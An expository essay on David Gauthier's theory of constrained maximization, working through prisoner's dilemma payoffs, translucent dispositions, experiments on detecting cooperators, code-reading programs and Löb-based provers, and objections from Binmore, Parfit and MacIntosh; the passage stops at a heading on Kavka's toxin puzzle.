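# Gauthier's constrained maximization and the rationality of conditional cooperation

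## Two strangers in a single prisoner's dilemma: Gauthier's argument and its arithmetic

Constrained maximization is a theory of rational choice that the Canadian philosopher David Gauthier developed in the 1970s and 1980s and set out most fully in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Gauthier worked in the contractarian tradition, which treats moral rules as terms that people would have reason to accept from one another. He wanted to derive at least part of morality from rational choice alone, without assuming that people care about each other or that anything is good apart from what somebody wants. His main claim is that a person who starts out wanting only to do as well as possible by her own standards should become someone who keeps fair bargains with others who keep theirs, even when cheating would benefit her more. The standard view in economics and game theory is that a rational agent always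 chooses the act that best serves her aims, so the claim drew objections from both philosophers and game theorists.

Gauthier himself once thought this claim was false. In *The Incompleat Egoist* (Gauthier 1983), a pair of Stanford lectures that sketch the book's argument, he recalls a talk he gave around 1965 on the conflict between morality and self-interest. Afterwards the philosopher Howard Sobel drew the table of a prisoner's dilemma and told Gauthier that this was what he had been talking about. For some years Gauthier took the dilemma to show that nobody could have a non-moral reason for being moral, but he later came to think that it provided such a reason.

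### The game and the Foole

Two strangers meet once and never again. Each must choose whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. Their payoffs are in utility, a number that measures how strongly an agent prefers an outcome, whatever the agent cares about. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature, so we can set the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
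| --- | --- | --- |
| **She cooperates** | u″ for each | 0 for her, 1 for the other |
| **She defects** | 1 for her, 0 for the other | u′ for each |

The payoffs are ordered 1 > u″ > u′ > 0. If the other player cooperates, a player gets 1 by defecting and u″ by cooperating. If the other defects, she gets u′ by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for each player either way, so both defect and get u′, although each would have got u″ if both had cooperated.

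The same structure occurs in larger groups. In an example that Gauthier adapts from the political scientist Russell Hardin, ten people can each pay $5 for one unit of a public good, and each unit is worth $1 to each person. If all pay, each gains $5. But someone who expects n of the others to pay gains n dollars by keeping her money and only n − 4 by paying, so nobody pays and everyone ends at zero.

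Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, takes payoffs to measure the preferences an agent would show when choosing with no other rational agent involved. This avoids the objection that "rational cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma" is a contradiction in terms. The objection assumes that a payoff already records everything that moves a player to choose, so a player who cooperates merely shows that the game was never a prisoner's dilemma. Sugden's definition leaves open what an agent should do when she meets another rational agent.

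Thomas Hobbes had raised the problem in *Leviathan* (1651) through a character called the Foole, who holds that "there is no such thing as Justice". The Foole accepts that making agreements can obviously be beneficial, but disputes that anyone has a reason to keep one when breaking it is more beneficial. *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained* (Esmaeili, 2021), following Gauthier, takes the Foole's point to be that a good reason for making an agreement is also a reason for keeping it only if that reason changes what keeping the agreement is worth. Hobbes's best-known remedy was a sovereign who punishes people for breaking agreements. Punishment changes the payoffs so that the players no longer face a prisoner's dilemma, but enforcing it takes resources. Gauthier wanted a solution that left the payoffs unchanged.

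He also saw that the obvious answer, that a population of Fooles does worse than a population of cooperators, fails because no single Foole can improve his lot by acting differently. Each Foole can fairly say that he suffers from other people's choices and not from his own. Gauthier replies that the Foole's way of choosing affects which situations he gets into, because people who can see how he chooses will treat him accordingly.

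### Two kinds of agent

*Morals by Agreement* compares two dispositions, or settled tendencies to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. A straightforward maximizer (SM), such as the Foole, always picks the act with the highest expected utility for himself, given what he expects others to do. A constrained maximizer (CM) does her part in a fair, mutually beneficial plan when she expects enough others to do theirs, and otherwise acts as an SM.

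*Rational Intention, Rational Action* (Mintoff 1993) quotes the book's full definition, which has two clauses. The first covers which plans a CM is prepared to join. Gauthier calls such a plan a joint strategy because it assigns a part to every participant, as a hunting party might post each hunter at a different spot. A CM is prepared to join if, were everyone to follow the plan, she would get at least as much as she would if everyone acted individually, and about as much as a fair bargain would give her. The second clause covers when she actually does her part. She estimates how likely the others are to do theirs, works out what she can expect from cooperating, and goes ahead if this is more than she would get if nobody cooperated.

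In that last step, she compares the expected value of cooperating with u′, the value of universal non-cooperation, rather than with the value of cheating. If u″ = 2/3 and u′ = 1/3, she cooperates whenever she thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so, since half of 2/3 is 1/3. An SM would defect at any probability.

Gauthier's test of fairness is a rule he calls minimax relative concession. Each party's concession is the fraction she gives up of the most she could have gained from cooperating, and the parties should choose the plan that makes the largest such fraction as small as possible. In the symmetrical game above, that plan is for both to cooperate. In asymmetrical games, the rule determines who gets how much, and a CM will reject a plan that falls well short of it even if the plan would leave her better off than no deal.

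Gauthier gives a strategic reason for this. If others know that a person will accept anything better than u′ = 1/3, they will offer her 0.34 and keep the rest. According to Esmaeili, Gauthier calls such a person "broadly compliant", while a CM is "narrowly compliant" and joins only plans that are nearly fair and nearly optimal. In the Stanford lectures, Gauthier adds that since everyone wants the best terms for herself, and everyone knows this, no one can expect other rational people to accept worse terms than the worst she would accept herself.

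A CM will keep her word to another CM even when her reputation is not at stake, which distinguishes her from an SM with foresight, who keeps her word to protect her reputation. The difference appears in the last round of a repeated game. In earlier rounds, both an SM and a CM may reward cooperation with cooperation, because doing so benefits them over the series. When both players know that the round is the last, a CM who expects the other player to be a CM still cooperates and an SM does not, as McClennen (1988) observes in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*. Gauthier goes further and imagines a person who knows that she will face such a conflict "once and only once in her life", so that a good reputation could not benefit her later. He says that she still has reason to be a CM if she and her partner can read each other's dispositions, and when she then cooperates she gives up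 utility that she will never get back.

McClennen also describes a game in which SMs and CMs act alike, though it uses a referee and Gauthier's claim is about games without one. Each player announces a choice, sees the other's and may revise their own. The referee carries out the choices once both players stop revising. If one player switches to defection, the other can see it and switch too, so even an SM cooperates.

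Several critics noticed a gap in the definition, which Mintoff sets out clearly. When two CMs meet and each knows for certain that the other is a CM, each will cooperate if she expects the other to. But neither can conclude from this alone that the other will, so they may both fail to cooperate. One repair is to say that a CM cooperates with anyone she believes to be a CM. The two would then cooperate, but the definition is circular because it relies on the idea of a CM without explaining what one is. The philosopher Richmond Campbell proposed that a CM look for an independent trait, the readiness to return cooperation when moving second, after seeing the other player cooperate. A CM would then be someone who has this trait and cooperates with exactly those she believes have it too. Gauthier's arithmetic needs some repair of this kind because it assumes that two CMs who recognise each other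 will cooperate.

### Hidden and visible dispositions

Which disposition would a person do better to have before she meets the stranger? Let r be the share of CMs in the population, so her partner is a CM with probability r.

Suppose first that dispositions are hidden. Then hers makes no difference to what the partner does. If the CMs in the population cooperate and the SMs defect, an SM cheats the cooperators and gets

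r + (1 − r)u′,

while a CM joins them and gets

ru″ + (1 − r)u′.

The SM is ahead by r(1 − u″), which is positive as long as there is anyone to cheat. This understates the SM's lead because, as McClennen notes, it leaves out the possibility that the CM mistakenly cooperates with someone who then defects. A CM who cannot tell people apart and trusts them all gets only ru″.

Now suppose that dispositions are transparent, meaning that others can see them with certainty. CMs see the SM for what he is and defect, so he gets u′ from everyone he meets. A CM gets u″ from other CMs and u′ from SMs, which comes to

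ru″ + (1 − r)u′.

This is the same figure the CM had before. Only the SM's figure has changed, because the people he would have cheated no longer cooperate with him. The CM is now ahead by r(u″ − u′), and if there are no other CMs the two tie. She does better because she gets opportunities that he doesn't, although she never makes better use of an opportunity than an SM would.

Gauthier presents these as two rival arguments and rejects the one that favours the SM, because it assumes that partners who would in fact have refused the SM would cooperate with him. Sobel, in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, takes both arguments to be about transparent agents. The rejected argument is mistaken for such agents but sound for people who cannot read each other.

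The comparison relies on two further simplifications. It covers only two dispositions, so it shows at most that being a CM beats being an SM, and some third disposition might beat both. It also treats r as fixed. Mintoff finds this inconsistent, because Gauthier insists that a rational agent choosing an act should treat other people as choosers who respond to her, but lets her choose a disposition as though theirs were fixed. Gauthier describes the choice of a disposition as only a device for asking which disposition does best, but Mintoff doubts that this removes the difficulty. In the transparent case, I expect that treating r as fixed does little harm to the arithmetic, because the CM does at least as well as the SM at every value of r.

 

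An SM who could pass for a CM would avoid this problem, since he would live among cooperators and collect the hidden-case payoff. Gauthier grants that pretence can sometimes be the rational policy but denies that it always must be, because other people may be too good at detecting it or keeping it up may be too great a strain. The result therefore depends on how well people can detect each other's dispositions, which neither the hidden nor the transparent case captures.

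### When others can see only partly

Gauthier's realistic case is translucency, in which people can judge each other's dispositions better than by guesswork but not with certainty. Let p be the chance that two CMs who meet recognise each other and cooperate. Let q be the chance that a CM who meets an SM mistakes him for a CM while he correctly identifies her as one, so that he cheats her.

Start the CM at u′, what she gets when nothing comes of a meeting. With probability r she meets another CM, and with probability p they recognise each other, which raises her payoff by u″ − u′. With probability 1 − r she meets an SM, and with probability q he fools her, which takes her from u′ down to 0. Her expected utility is therefore

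u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′.

The SM also starts at u′. He does better only when he meets a CM and fools her, which has probability rq and raises his payoff by 1 − u′. He expects

u′ + rq(1 − u′).

The CM is ahead when rp(u″ − u′) is greater than rq(1 − u′) + (1 − r)qu′. Dividing both sides by rq(u″ − u′) gives the condition that Esmaeili quotes from Gauthier:

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/[r(u″ − u′)].

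The first term on the right is a cheat's gain relative to a cooperator's. The second is the victim's loss relative to the gain from cooperating, weighted by the odds of meeting an SM. If q = 0, there is no cheating, and the CM does better whenever p and r are above zero. If p = 1 as well, the two expectations become those of the transparent case.

If u′ = 1/3 and u″ = 2/3, the first term is 2 and the second is (1 − r)/r, so the condition simplifies to p/q > 1 + 1/r. The translucent rows here use p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, so p/q = 4.

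| Dispositions | Share of CMs (r) | CM expects | SM expects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| Transparent | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| Translucent | 0.5 | 0.433 | 0.400 |
| Hidden | 0.1 | 0.367 | 0.400 |
| Transparent | 0.1 | 0.367 | 0.333 |
| Translucent | 0.1 | 0.300 | 0.347 |

When half the population are CMs, the ratio has to exceed 3, so a ratio of 4 is enough. When only a tenth are CMs, it has to exceed 11, and at a ratio of 4 a CM gets less than even the 0.333 she could have had by never cooperating. A ratio of 4 breaks even when a third of the population are CMs (r = 1/3).

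The objection about treating r as fixed is strong here, because each person does better as an SM when r is below one third and as a CM when it is above. If people gradually adopt whichever disposition does better, a population that starts with few CMs will lose them and one that starts with many will gain more. Gauthier's argument gives a person in the second population a reason to be a CM, but it gives a lone CM among SMs no reason to stay one unless she is very hard to fool.

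The threshold is above 1 whatever the payoffs, because 1 is greater than u″, which makes the first term greater than 1, and the second term can't be negative. So CMs do better than SMs only if they recognise each other more often than SMs fool them. Someone who trusts everybody has p = 1 and q = 1 and does worse than the SM at every r. The size of the threshold depends a good deal on the payoffs, though. With u′ = 0.1 and u″ = 0.9, cooperation brings nearly as much as cheating, and mutual defection is nearly as bad as being exploited. The threshold at r = 0.1 is then only 2.25, and the CM with p = 0.8 and q = 0.2 expects 0.146 against the SM's 0.118, even though nine people in ten are SMs.

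The formula leaves out one case, in which a CM mistakes another CM for an SM and defects while the other cooperates. The defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. Their average of 0.5 is more than the u′ of 1/3 that the formula assigns to failed meetings, so on these numbers the formula slightly understates what CMs can expect.

As Gauthier says, whether real people have a high enough p and a low enough q is an empirical question, and psychologists have tested how well strangers spot a cheat. He adds that these values can change, since people who stand to gain from cooperation have reason to get better at reading others and being read themselves. If they neglect this and then find that constraint doesn't benefit them, he attributes the irrationality to their neglect. That is fair as advice, but SMs have just as much reason to get better at disguise, and p and q matter only through their ratio.

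### Big and Little

This argument concerns people who have something to offer each other. A critic of Gauthier imagines two men, Big and Little, to show what happens when people don't. Each can make one happy day for himself or give two happy days to the other. Big can also burn Little alive, which would give Big three happy days. Big cares only about his own happiness.

If both give, Big gets two days. If he burns Little, he gets three. Even if Little gave his two days and took nothing back, Big would have only those and one of his own, which is also three. So no fair plan beats what Big can get by acting alone, and the first clause of the CM definition never applies. Big can be a CM, visibly and sincerely, and still burn Little. The less Little can contribute, the less Big needs to gain from the fire to prefer it. If each could give the other only 1.1 days, a fire worth 1.2 would beat the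 fair exchange. The arithmetic of p, q and r doesn't help Little, because it assumes that u″ is greater than u′ for both parties.

Part of Gauthier's answer is to accept the result. He says that not all of traditional morality will survive his test, and that as it stands it may be "no more than a ragbag of views". He wants to find the constraints a rational person has reason to accept whatever she happens to want, and he prefers a smaller morality that binds even an egoist to a larger one that an egoist could ignore. He also limits what the strong can bring to the bargain. The parties settle terms as if before any existing social order, with only their natural abilities. *Morals by Agreement* adds a proviso that forbids them to improve their own position by worsening that of the people they mean to cooperate with, so a man who has robbed his neighbour can't bargain with what he stole.

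These limits protect weaker partners, but the proviso covers only people with whom Big has reason to cooperate, and he has no reason to cooperate with Little. Gauthier can also point out that utility measures whatever an agent cares about, and that people who live by fair cooperation tend to grow fond of one another. If Big cared enough about Little, the fire would no longer be worth three days to him. But then Big's affection would save Little, and Gauthier meant his argument to work without affection.

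## People who judge each other and programs that read each other's code

Gauthier's condition compares p, the chance that two CMs recognise each other, with q, the chance that an SM fools a CM. Nobody has measured either number directly, because an experimenter can see what a subject does but not the disposition behind it. Psychologists have measured a similar quantity, how well people guess a partner's choice in a prisoner's dilemma played for money.

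### Guessing a stranger's choice

The economist Robert Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan ran the best-known of these experiments in 1993. They let 99 students who had not met talk in groups of three for 30 minutes. The students knew they would then play a prisoner's dilemma, and they could make promises, which nobody would enforce. Each student guessed what the other two would do, and the guesses were better than chance. In *We can see inside* (2016), Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay ran three similar experiments and pooled the results with those of the original and two other replications, for a total of about 700 participants.

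They measured accuracy with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a guesser predicts cooperation when the partner cooperates, divided by the odds when the partner defects. A ratio of 1 means the guesses are no better than chance. The pooled ratio was 2.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57, so people did guess better than chance overall. But results varied considerably between studies. The three new ones gave ratios of 0.90, 2.19 and 4.00, and the first of these, which had the largest groups, showed no sign of accuracy.

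People also seem to judge more accurately when they know what they are looking for. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) had 105 students chat in threes for ten minutes and only then told them about the game. The students cooperated in 66% of their choices. When they guessed how their partners had treated them, they were right 109 times out of 206, against 108.1 expected by chance. Guessing "cooperate" every time would have been right 136 times. About 87% of the guesses matched what the guesser had just chosen to do to that partner, so the students may have been projecting their own choices. Gauthier's CMs know that they are considering a joint plan, so a game announced before the conversation is a fairer test of his argument. People may pick up something even without conversation. In *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative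 behaviour from first and second impressions*, Schniter and Shields (2024) asked raters to guess players' choices from photos or short videos.

Frank's team paid $3, $2, $1 and $0 for the four outcomes, which rescale to the earlier example's payoffs of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. In that example, p/q had to exceed 1 + 1/r, which is never less than 2. Suppose a CM trusts 80% of the people who will cooperate. At an odds ratio of 2.19, she also trusts about 65% of those who will defect. If players read each other independently and equally well, p is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and q is 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52, so p/q is about 1.2. At the top of the confidence interval, it would be only about 1.5. A more suspicious CM would have a higher p/q, but it could never exceed the odds ratio, and she would get close to that limit only by trusting almost no one.

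So in the game Frank's subjects played, a CM with this skill would do worse than an SM however many other CMs there were. A larger gain from cooperation would help her. With u′ = 0.1 and u″ = 0.9, a ratio of 1.2 is enough for a CM to do better than an SM once more than five eighths of the population are CMs.

This calculation treats a cooperative choice as the mark of a CM, which is only roughly right because a CM who distrusts her partner defects, and the experimenter counts her as a defector. People also usually make agreements with partners they have known for more than half an hour. In one replication, by the economist Jeannette Brosig, the few participants who already knew each other always guessed correctly. But in the first study by Sparks and colleagues, acquaintances were right 70% of the time, below the 74.5% expected by chance. This is too little evidence to tell how much acquaintance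 helps.

### The skilled deceiver

An average also obscures how well unusually good deceivers can do. In the earlier translucent case (half the population are CMs, p = 0.8 and q = 0.2), a CM expects 0.433 and an ordinary SM expects 0.400. An SM who fools CMs 30% of the time instead of 20% matches the CM, and one who fools them 60% of the time expects 0.533. Other people respond to what a person seems to be, so someone with this talent gains most by seeming to be a CM while remaining an SM. The philosophers Geoffrey Sayre-McCord and Holly Smith raised this kind of objection to Gauthier.

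Manson and colleagues found a hint that such people exist. Their subjects filled in a questionnaire on psychopathic traits such as callousness and manipulativeness. Once the researchers allowed for the guesser's own choice, partners who scored higher on these traits were more likely to be trusted. This effect was no longer statistically significant when the model also included gestures and posture. High scorers were also less likely to cooperate with partners who had often interrupted them.

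Gauthier's reply is again that people can train their powers of detection, but deceivers can train too. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes the resulting arms race, which may end in a standoff or favour one side. In the running example, the deceiver has more at stake in any one meeting, because he gains 2/3 if he fools the CM, while she loses 1/3. And where SMs are rare, a CM seldom meets one but an SM often meets CMs, so he uses his skill at deception more than she uses her skill at detecting SMs. But reading people well also helps her find other CMs, which gives her a second reason to train.

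I think the objection succeeds against the claim that every rational person should become a constrained maximizer. Gauthier's reply concerns how a population might improve, and it gives a skilled deceiver no reason to change while he can still fool people. Gauthier's argument then applies only to people who can't count on deceiving others, which may well be most of us.

### Cooperating because one feels visible

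Most laboratory games are anonymous, so players can't judge each other's intentions, yet many still cooperate. *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern 2016) explains this by players' beliefs about how visible their own intentions are. Suppose a player who cooperates loses c and gives the other player a larger benefit b. A player who intends to cooperate thinks the other will cooperate with probability β. He also thinks that if he switched to defecting, the other would notice with probability α and defect in response.

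If he cooperates, he expects βb − c. If he defects, he saves the cost, but the other now cooperates only with probability β(1 − α), so he expects β(1 − α)b. Cooperating is better when

αβb > c.

With α = 0 he should always defect, as in the standard theory. With β = 0.7, he should cooperate if α is above about 0.48 when the benefit is three times the cost, or above about 0.14 when the benefit is ten times the cost.

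The model fits experiments in which people cooperate more as the benefit grows and less as the cost grows. It also fits a finding by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky that 90% of people defected when they knew the other player's choice, but only 63% did when they didn't know it. The model explains the difference by the fact that a choice the other player has already made can't respond to one's own. The same approach predicts that people contribute more to a public good in larger groups, as experimenters have observed. A different model, in which players care about total welfare and about whoever ends up worst off, also predicts these patterns. Capraro and Halpern expect that the patterns have several causes.

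The explanation requires only that people believe they are visible, and the detection figures above suggest that this belief is often false. If a partner trusts 80% of cooperators and 65% of defectors and acts on her guesses, then defecting lowers the chance that she cooperates by only 15 percentage points. Cooperating would then be the better choice only if b were more than about 6.5 times c, and in the experiment by Frank's team it was twice c. Psychologists have found that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies, which would help to explain why people cooperate anyway. But these players are SMs rather than CMs, because each picks the act that he expects to serve him best, given his belief that his partner can see through him.

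### Writing the disposition out as a program

Programs remove the uncertainty about visibility, since one program can read another's code exactly. But somebody has to write the disposition as code, and the gap in Gauthier's definition then becomes a practical problem. If two programs both follow the rule "cooperate if the other would cooperate with me", the first has to work out what the second would do, which depends on what the first would do, and neither ever reaches an answer. The problem is worse if one program copies its opponent's move and the other does the opposite of its opponent's move, because no pair of moves fits both rules.

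The philosopher Peter Danielson wrote programs that get around this difficulty. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains, he treated an agent as a program that can read and run other programs, and he built an approximation of the CM that does cooperate with itself. He also built a reciprocal cooperator, which cooperates only if the other would return both cooperation and defection in kind. An unconditional cooperator would not return defection, so the reciprocal cooperator defects against it and gets the full payoff of 1.

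With the payoffs used so far, each program in the left-hand column scores as follows against the program at the top.

| | Unconditional cooperator | Unconditional defector | CM | Reciprocal cooperator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| **Unconditional defector** | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **CM** | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

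The reciprocal cooperator never scores less than the CM here, and it scores more whenever it meets an unconditional cooperator. If a fifth of the population cooperate unconditionally and the rest are CMs or reciprocal cooperators, a CM averages 0.667 and a reciprocal cooperator averages 0.733. So the CM isn't the best disposition in this population, even though it beats the SM.

Gauthier could answer that unconditional cooperators do badly and should become rare, after which the two dispositions tie. That is plausible, but a tie gives nobody a reason to prefer the CM. A better answer is that some programs may cooperate only with those that cooperate with unconditional cooperators. The CM gets 2/3 from these programs and the reciprocal cooperator gets 1/3, so with enough of them the CM is ahead again. Which disposition does best depends on who else is in the population, and I doubt that any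 single disposition is best in every population. This matters for Gauthier's larger project because the reciprocal cooperator cooperates only with those who would retaliate, which is much less than most people mean by morality.

### Copies and provers

Computer scientists have studied the related question of which programs people would submit if the programs could read each other's code. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea of a program equilibrium, a pair of programs such that neither owner gains by submitting a different one. His simplest example is a program that compares the opponent's code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. If both owners submit it, each gets 2/3. If one owner switches to any other program, the opponent's program defects and the switcher gets at most 1/3, so neither owner gains by switching.

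This program avoids the circle because it doesn't try to predict what its opponent would do. But it defects against any program that differs from it by even one character, including one that would have cooperated with it. If two groups of programmers wrote the same idea in different code, their programs would defect against each other.

A more flexible program searches all proofs up to some maximum length for one showing that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. Nobody can exploit such a prover, as long as its rules of proof never lead to a false conclusion. But the circularity seems to return when two provers meet, and one might expect both searches to fail, since each program cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will.

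They succeed, because of a result in logic that Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb's theorem concerns a formal system of proof, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic. If the system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" for some statement S, then it can prove S itself. Let S be the statement that both provers cooperate. The argument then goes like this:

1. Suppose that S has a proof short enough for both provers to find.
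2. Each prover finds it, learns that the other will cooperate, and cooperates. So S is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 use only the two programs' code, so the formal system can reproduce them. It can therefore prove that if S has a short enough proof, then S is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, adapted to proofs of limited length, S has such a proof, provided the limit is high enough.
5. Both provers find the proof and cooperate.

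The theorem justifies step 4 by constructing a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L has a proof, then S is true". Suppose that L has a proof. The system can then prove both L and that L has a proof, which together give a proof of S. By step 3, S is then true. So if L has a proof, S is true, which is equivalent to L. The system has now proved L, so L has a proof, and S follows.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, checked this result by computer and worked out how the prover fares against other programs. The prover cooperates with unconditional cooperators, as a CM does. They also paired it with a more trusting program, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout one program's code gives the other's code, and they used this symmetry to show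 that the two must make opposite moves. Since no program can exploit the prover, the prover defects and the trusting program cooperates, so the trusting program is exploited even though it can read its opponent's code.

A cautious variant behaves more like the reciprocal cooperator. It cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against an unconditional defector, so it exploits unconditional cooperators. If two such programs have the same limit on proof length, whether they cooperate with each other depends on an open question in logic about how long a proof must be to show that another proof search will fail.

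### Seeing only part of the code

Full access to an opponent's code corresponds to Gauthier's transparent case. Duclaux and colleagues model something closer to translucency by giving each program probabilities for which program it faces, instead of the code itself. They prove that if each player can replace a program with another that looks the same to the opponent but acts differently, programs that don't randomise can sustain only the equilibria of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means mutual defection. If both programs cooperate, a player can swap in a lookalike that defects, as the skilled deceiver does, and the opponent will still cooperate because the change is undetectable. Mutual defection follows even if only one player has this power, because that player will defect and the other then does better to defect as well.

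Eight programs competed in simulations of partial transparency, and those that scored better than average became more common over time. Transparency, meaning how much the programs could learn about each other, ranged from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The simulations also varied how confident a program had to be before it cooperated. When programs required 80% confidence, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became possible, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required 50% confidence needed a transparency of only 0.14 if the signals concerned behaviour, or 0.07 if they concerned code. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

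The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs and the payoffs, and at a few low levels of transparency the populations cycled without settling. Still, the simulations support Gauthier's view that partial visibility can be enough. They also support the earlier worry about a lone CM among SMs. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency, because a player facing a program that always defects gains nothing by submitting one that cooperates.

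### Is it still a prisoner's dilemma?

The economist Ken Binmore objected that all this changes the subject. In a prisoner's dilemma each player chooses an act, and the other player's act doesn't depend on it. Players who choose visible dispositions are in a different game. With transparent CMs and SMs, its payoffs are these:

| | The other is a CM | The other is an SM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **She is a CM** | 2/3 for each | 1/3 for each |
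| **She is an SM** | 1/3 for each | 1/3 for each |

Being a CM never leaves her worse off in this game and sometimes leaves her better off. An ordinary maximizer would choose it, so the choice is already rational under orthodox game theory and needs no new account of rationality. The same is true of submitting programs. Beckmann (2005), in *Preferences, Counterfactuals and Maximisation*, similarly concludes that attempts to make sense of constrained maximization either reduce to orthodox game theory or conflict with its basic assumptions.

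Binmore is right about the two tables, and Gauthier's best reply is to grant the point. Gauthier mainly cares about how people should live, and people do carry their characters from one encounter to the next, where others can partly see them. If so, they are really playing the larger game, and someone who looks only at the smaller table will choose badly. How far this is true depends on p and q, and the experimental results for strangers are less favorable than Gauthier needs.

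The reply also leaves a problem that doesn't arise for programs. Once an owner has submitted a program, she has no further choice to make. A person who has convinced her partner that she is a CM still has to act, and she then faces the original table, in which defecting is better for her whatever her partner does. Gauthier therefore has to show that acting on the disposition is rational, as well as acquiring it.

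## Two farmers and a harvest: is it rational to keep the agreement?

David Hume's story of two farmers, here called Ann and Ben, isolates this problem. It comes from *A Treatise of Human Nature*, and Gauthier (1994) retells it in *Assure and Threaten*. Ann's corn is ripe today and Ben's will be ripe tomorrow, and each harvest goes better with two people than with one. Ben has helped Ann bring in her corn today, and she has to decide whether to help him tomorrow. In Gauthier's version, she is about to sell her farm and retire to Florida, so she has no reputation to protect, and she doesn't care how Ben gets on.

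The earlier payoffs fit this case, with helping as cooperation and staying at home as defection. If Ann is an SM, she stays at home once Ben has helped her, because she gets 1 by doing so and only 2/3 by helping him. Ben can work this out beforehand. He would get 0 by helping her and 1/3 by not helping, so he doesn't help, and each gets 1/3. A CM would return the help, so if Ben can see that Ann is a CM, he helps her and each gets 2/3.

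The two strangers chose without seeing each other's choice, but Ann already knows that Ben has helped. A CM in her position still helps, even though her disposition can bring her no further benefit and acting on it now subtracts 1/3 from her payoff.

Ann can't solve the problem by lying, because Gauthier supposes that she lies badly and that Ben is a good judge of sincerity. Her assurance must be sincere, so she must intend to help. But an SM who understands herself knows that she will have decisive reason to stay at home, and expects to act on it, so she can't form that intention and can't make Ben the offer.

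### From a rational disposition to a rational act

*Morals by Agreement* argues roughly as follows. It is rational for Ann to become someone who returns help, because otherwise Ben won't help her. If it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is rational to act on it. So it is rational for Ann to return Ben's help. A straightforward maximizer can accept the first claim, and most of the criticism concerns the second.

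One critic tests Gauthier's claim with a man called Eccentric Ed, who offers you ten million dollars to press a button. For the next four hours, the button will dispose you to tear out a handful of your hair whenever someone shouts "Eureka!" You press it, take the money and go home, where your roommate shouts "Eureka!" over a jigsaw puzzle. Pressing the button was rational, but tearing out your hair hardly seems to be, because Ed paid you for pressing the button, whatever you did afterwards. Ben, by contrast, helped Ann because of what he expected her to do. A defender of Gauthier could therefore limit the claim to dispositions that benefit us because other people expect us to act on them.

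The claim must also be limited to dispositions that people have actually acquired. If you foolishly turned Ed down, or never met him, there is still a possible situation in which it would be rational to acquire the disposition, but that gives you no reason to tear out your hair now. This limit doesn't affect Ann, who made an actual agreement, but it does affect Gauthier's larger theory, which requires people to keep to terms they would have reached in a bargain that never took place.

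### Rational irrationality

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) illustrates this with what he calls Schelling's Case. A robber tells a man to open his safe and threatens to start killing his children if he refuses. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him. While the drug lasts, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them.

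The man was rational to take the drug. Gauthier replied that his crazy acts were rational too, because they convinced the robber that threats were pointless. Parfit then changed the case so that the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does. In this version, burning the manuscripts achieves nothing, yet it still results from a disposition that the man is better off having. If acts are rational whenever they result from such a disposition, burning the manuscripts is rational, which Parfit finds very hard to believe. He would likewise say that Ann's disposition won her Ben's help and that the work she does for him tomorrow is an unwelcome side-effect of it.

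A natural repair is to say that acting on a disposition is rational only while having it still benefits the agent, but Parfit points out that this would undermine Gauthier's case for keeping promises. The man with the drug could then rationally stop being crazy as soon as the robber left. But once Ann's corn was in, she too would do better to lose her trustworthiness for a day, unless she were negotiating another agreement at the time.

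Parfit also reports the philosopher Shelly Kagan's objection to the way Gauthier first argued for his view. Gauthier started from the standard theory, that a rational act is the one that can be expected to serve the agent best, and argued that people who accept it would do better to replace it with his. Kagan objects that the two theories contradict each other. If the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false, and if the standard theory is false, its recommendations give us no reason to accept his.

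MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, distinguishes two things Ann's disposition might be. One is a mechanism, such as a strong habit or a compulsion induced by hypnosis, that makes her help Ben regardless of what she wants at the time. This would explain why she helps him but wouldn't justify it, and once her corn was in, she should escape the mechanism if she could.

Alternatively, her disposition might be a new preference for cooperating with people who share that preference. If cooperating is worth an extra 0.4 to her, helping Ben brings her about 1.07 in total, more than the 1 she would get by staying at home. She then helps him willingly and rationally. But she is now an ordinary maximizer who values cooperation, and she isn't constraining herself. MacIntosh prefers this second interpretation and thinks most of what Gauthier says fits it. He also argues there is no third possibility,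 because an act either expresses what the agent prefers at the time or it doesn't.

Gauthier's later work can be read as an attempt to find a third possibility, in which Ann forms an intention to help and tomorrow treats it as a reason, although she would still prefer to stay at home. The philosopher Gregory Kavka had already published a puzzle about whether an intention can provide such a reason.

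### The toxin puzzle

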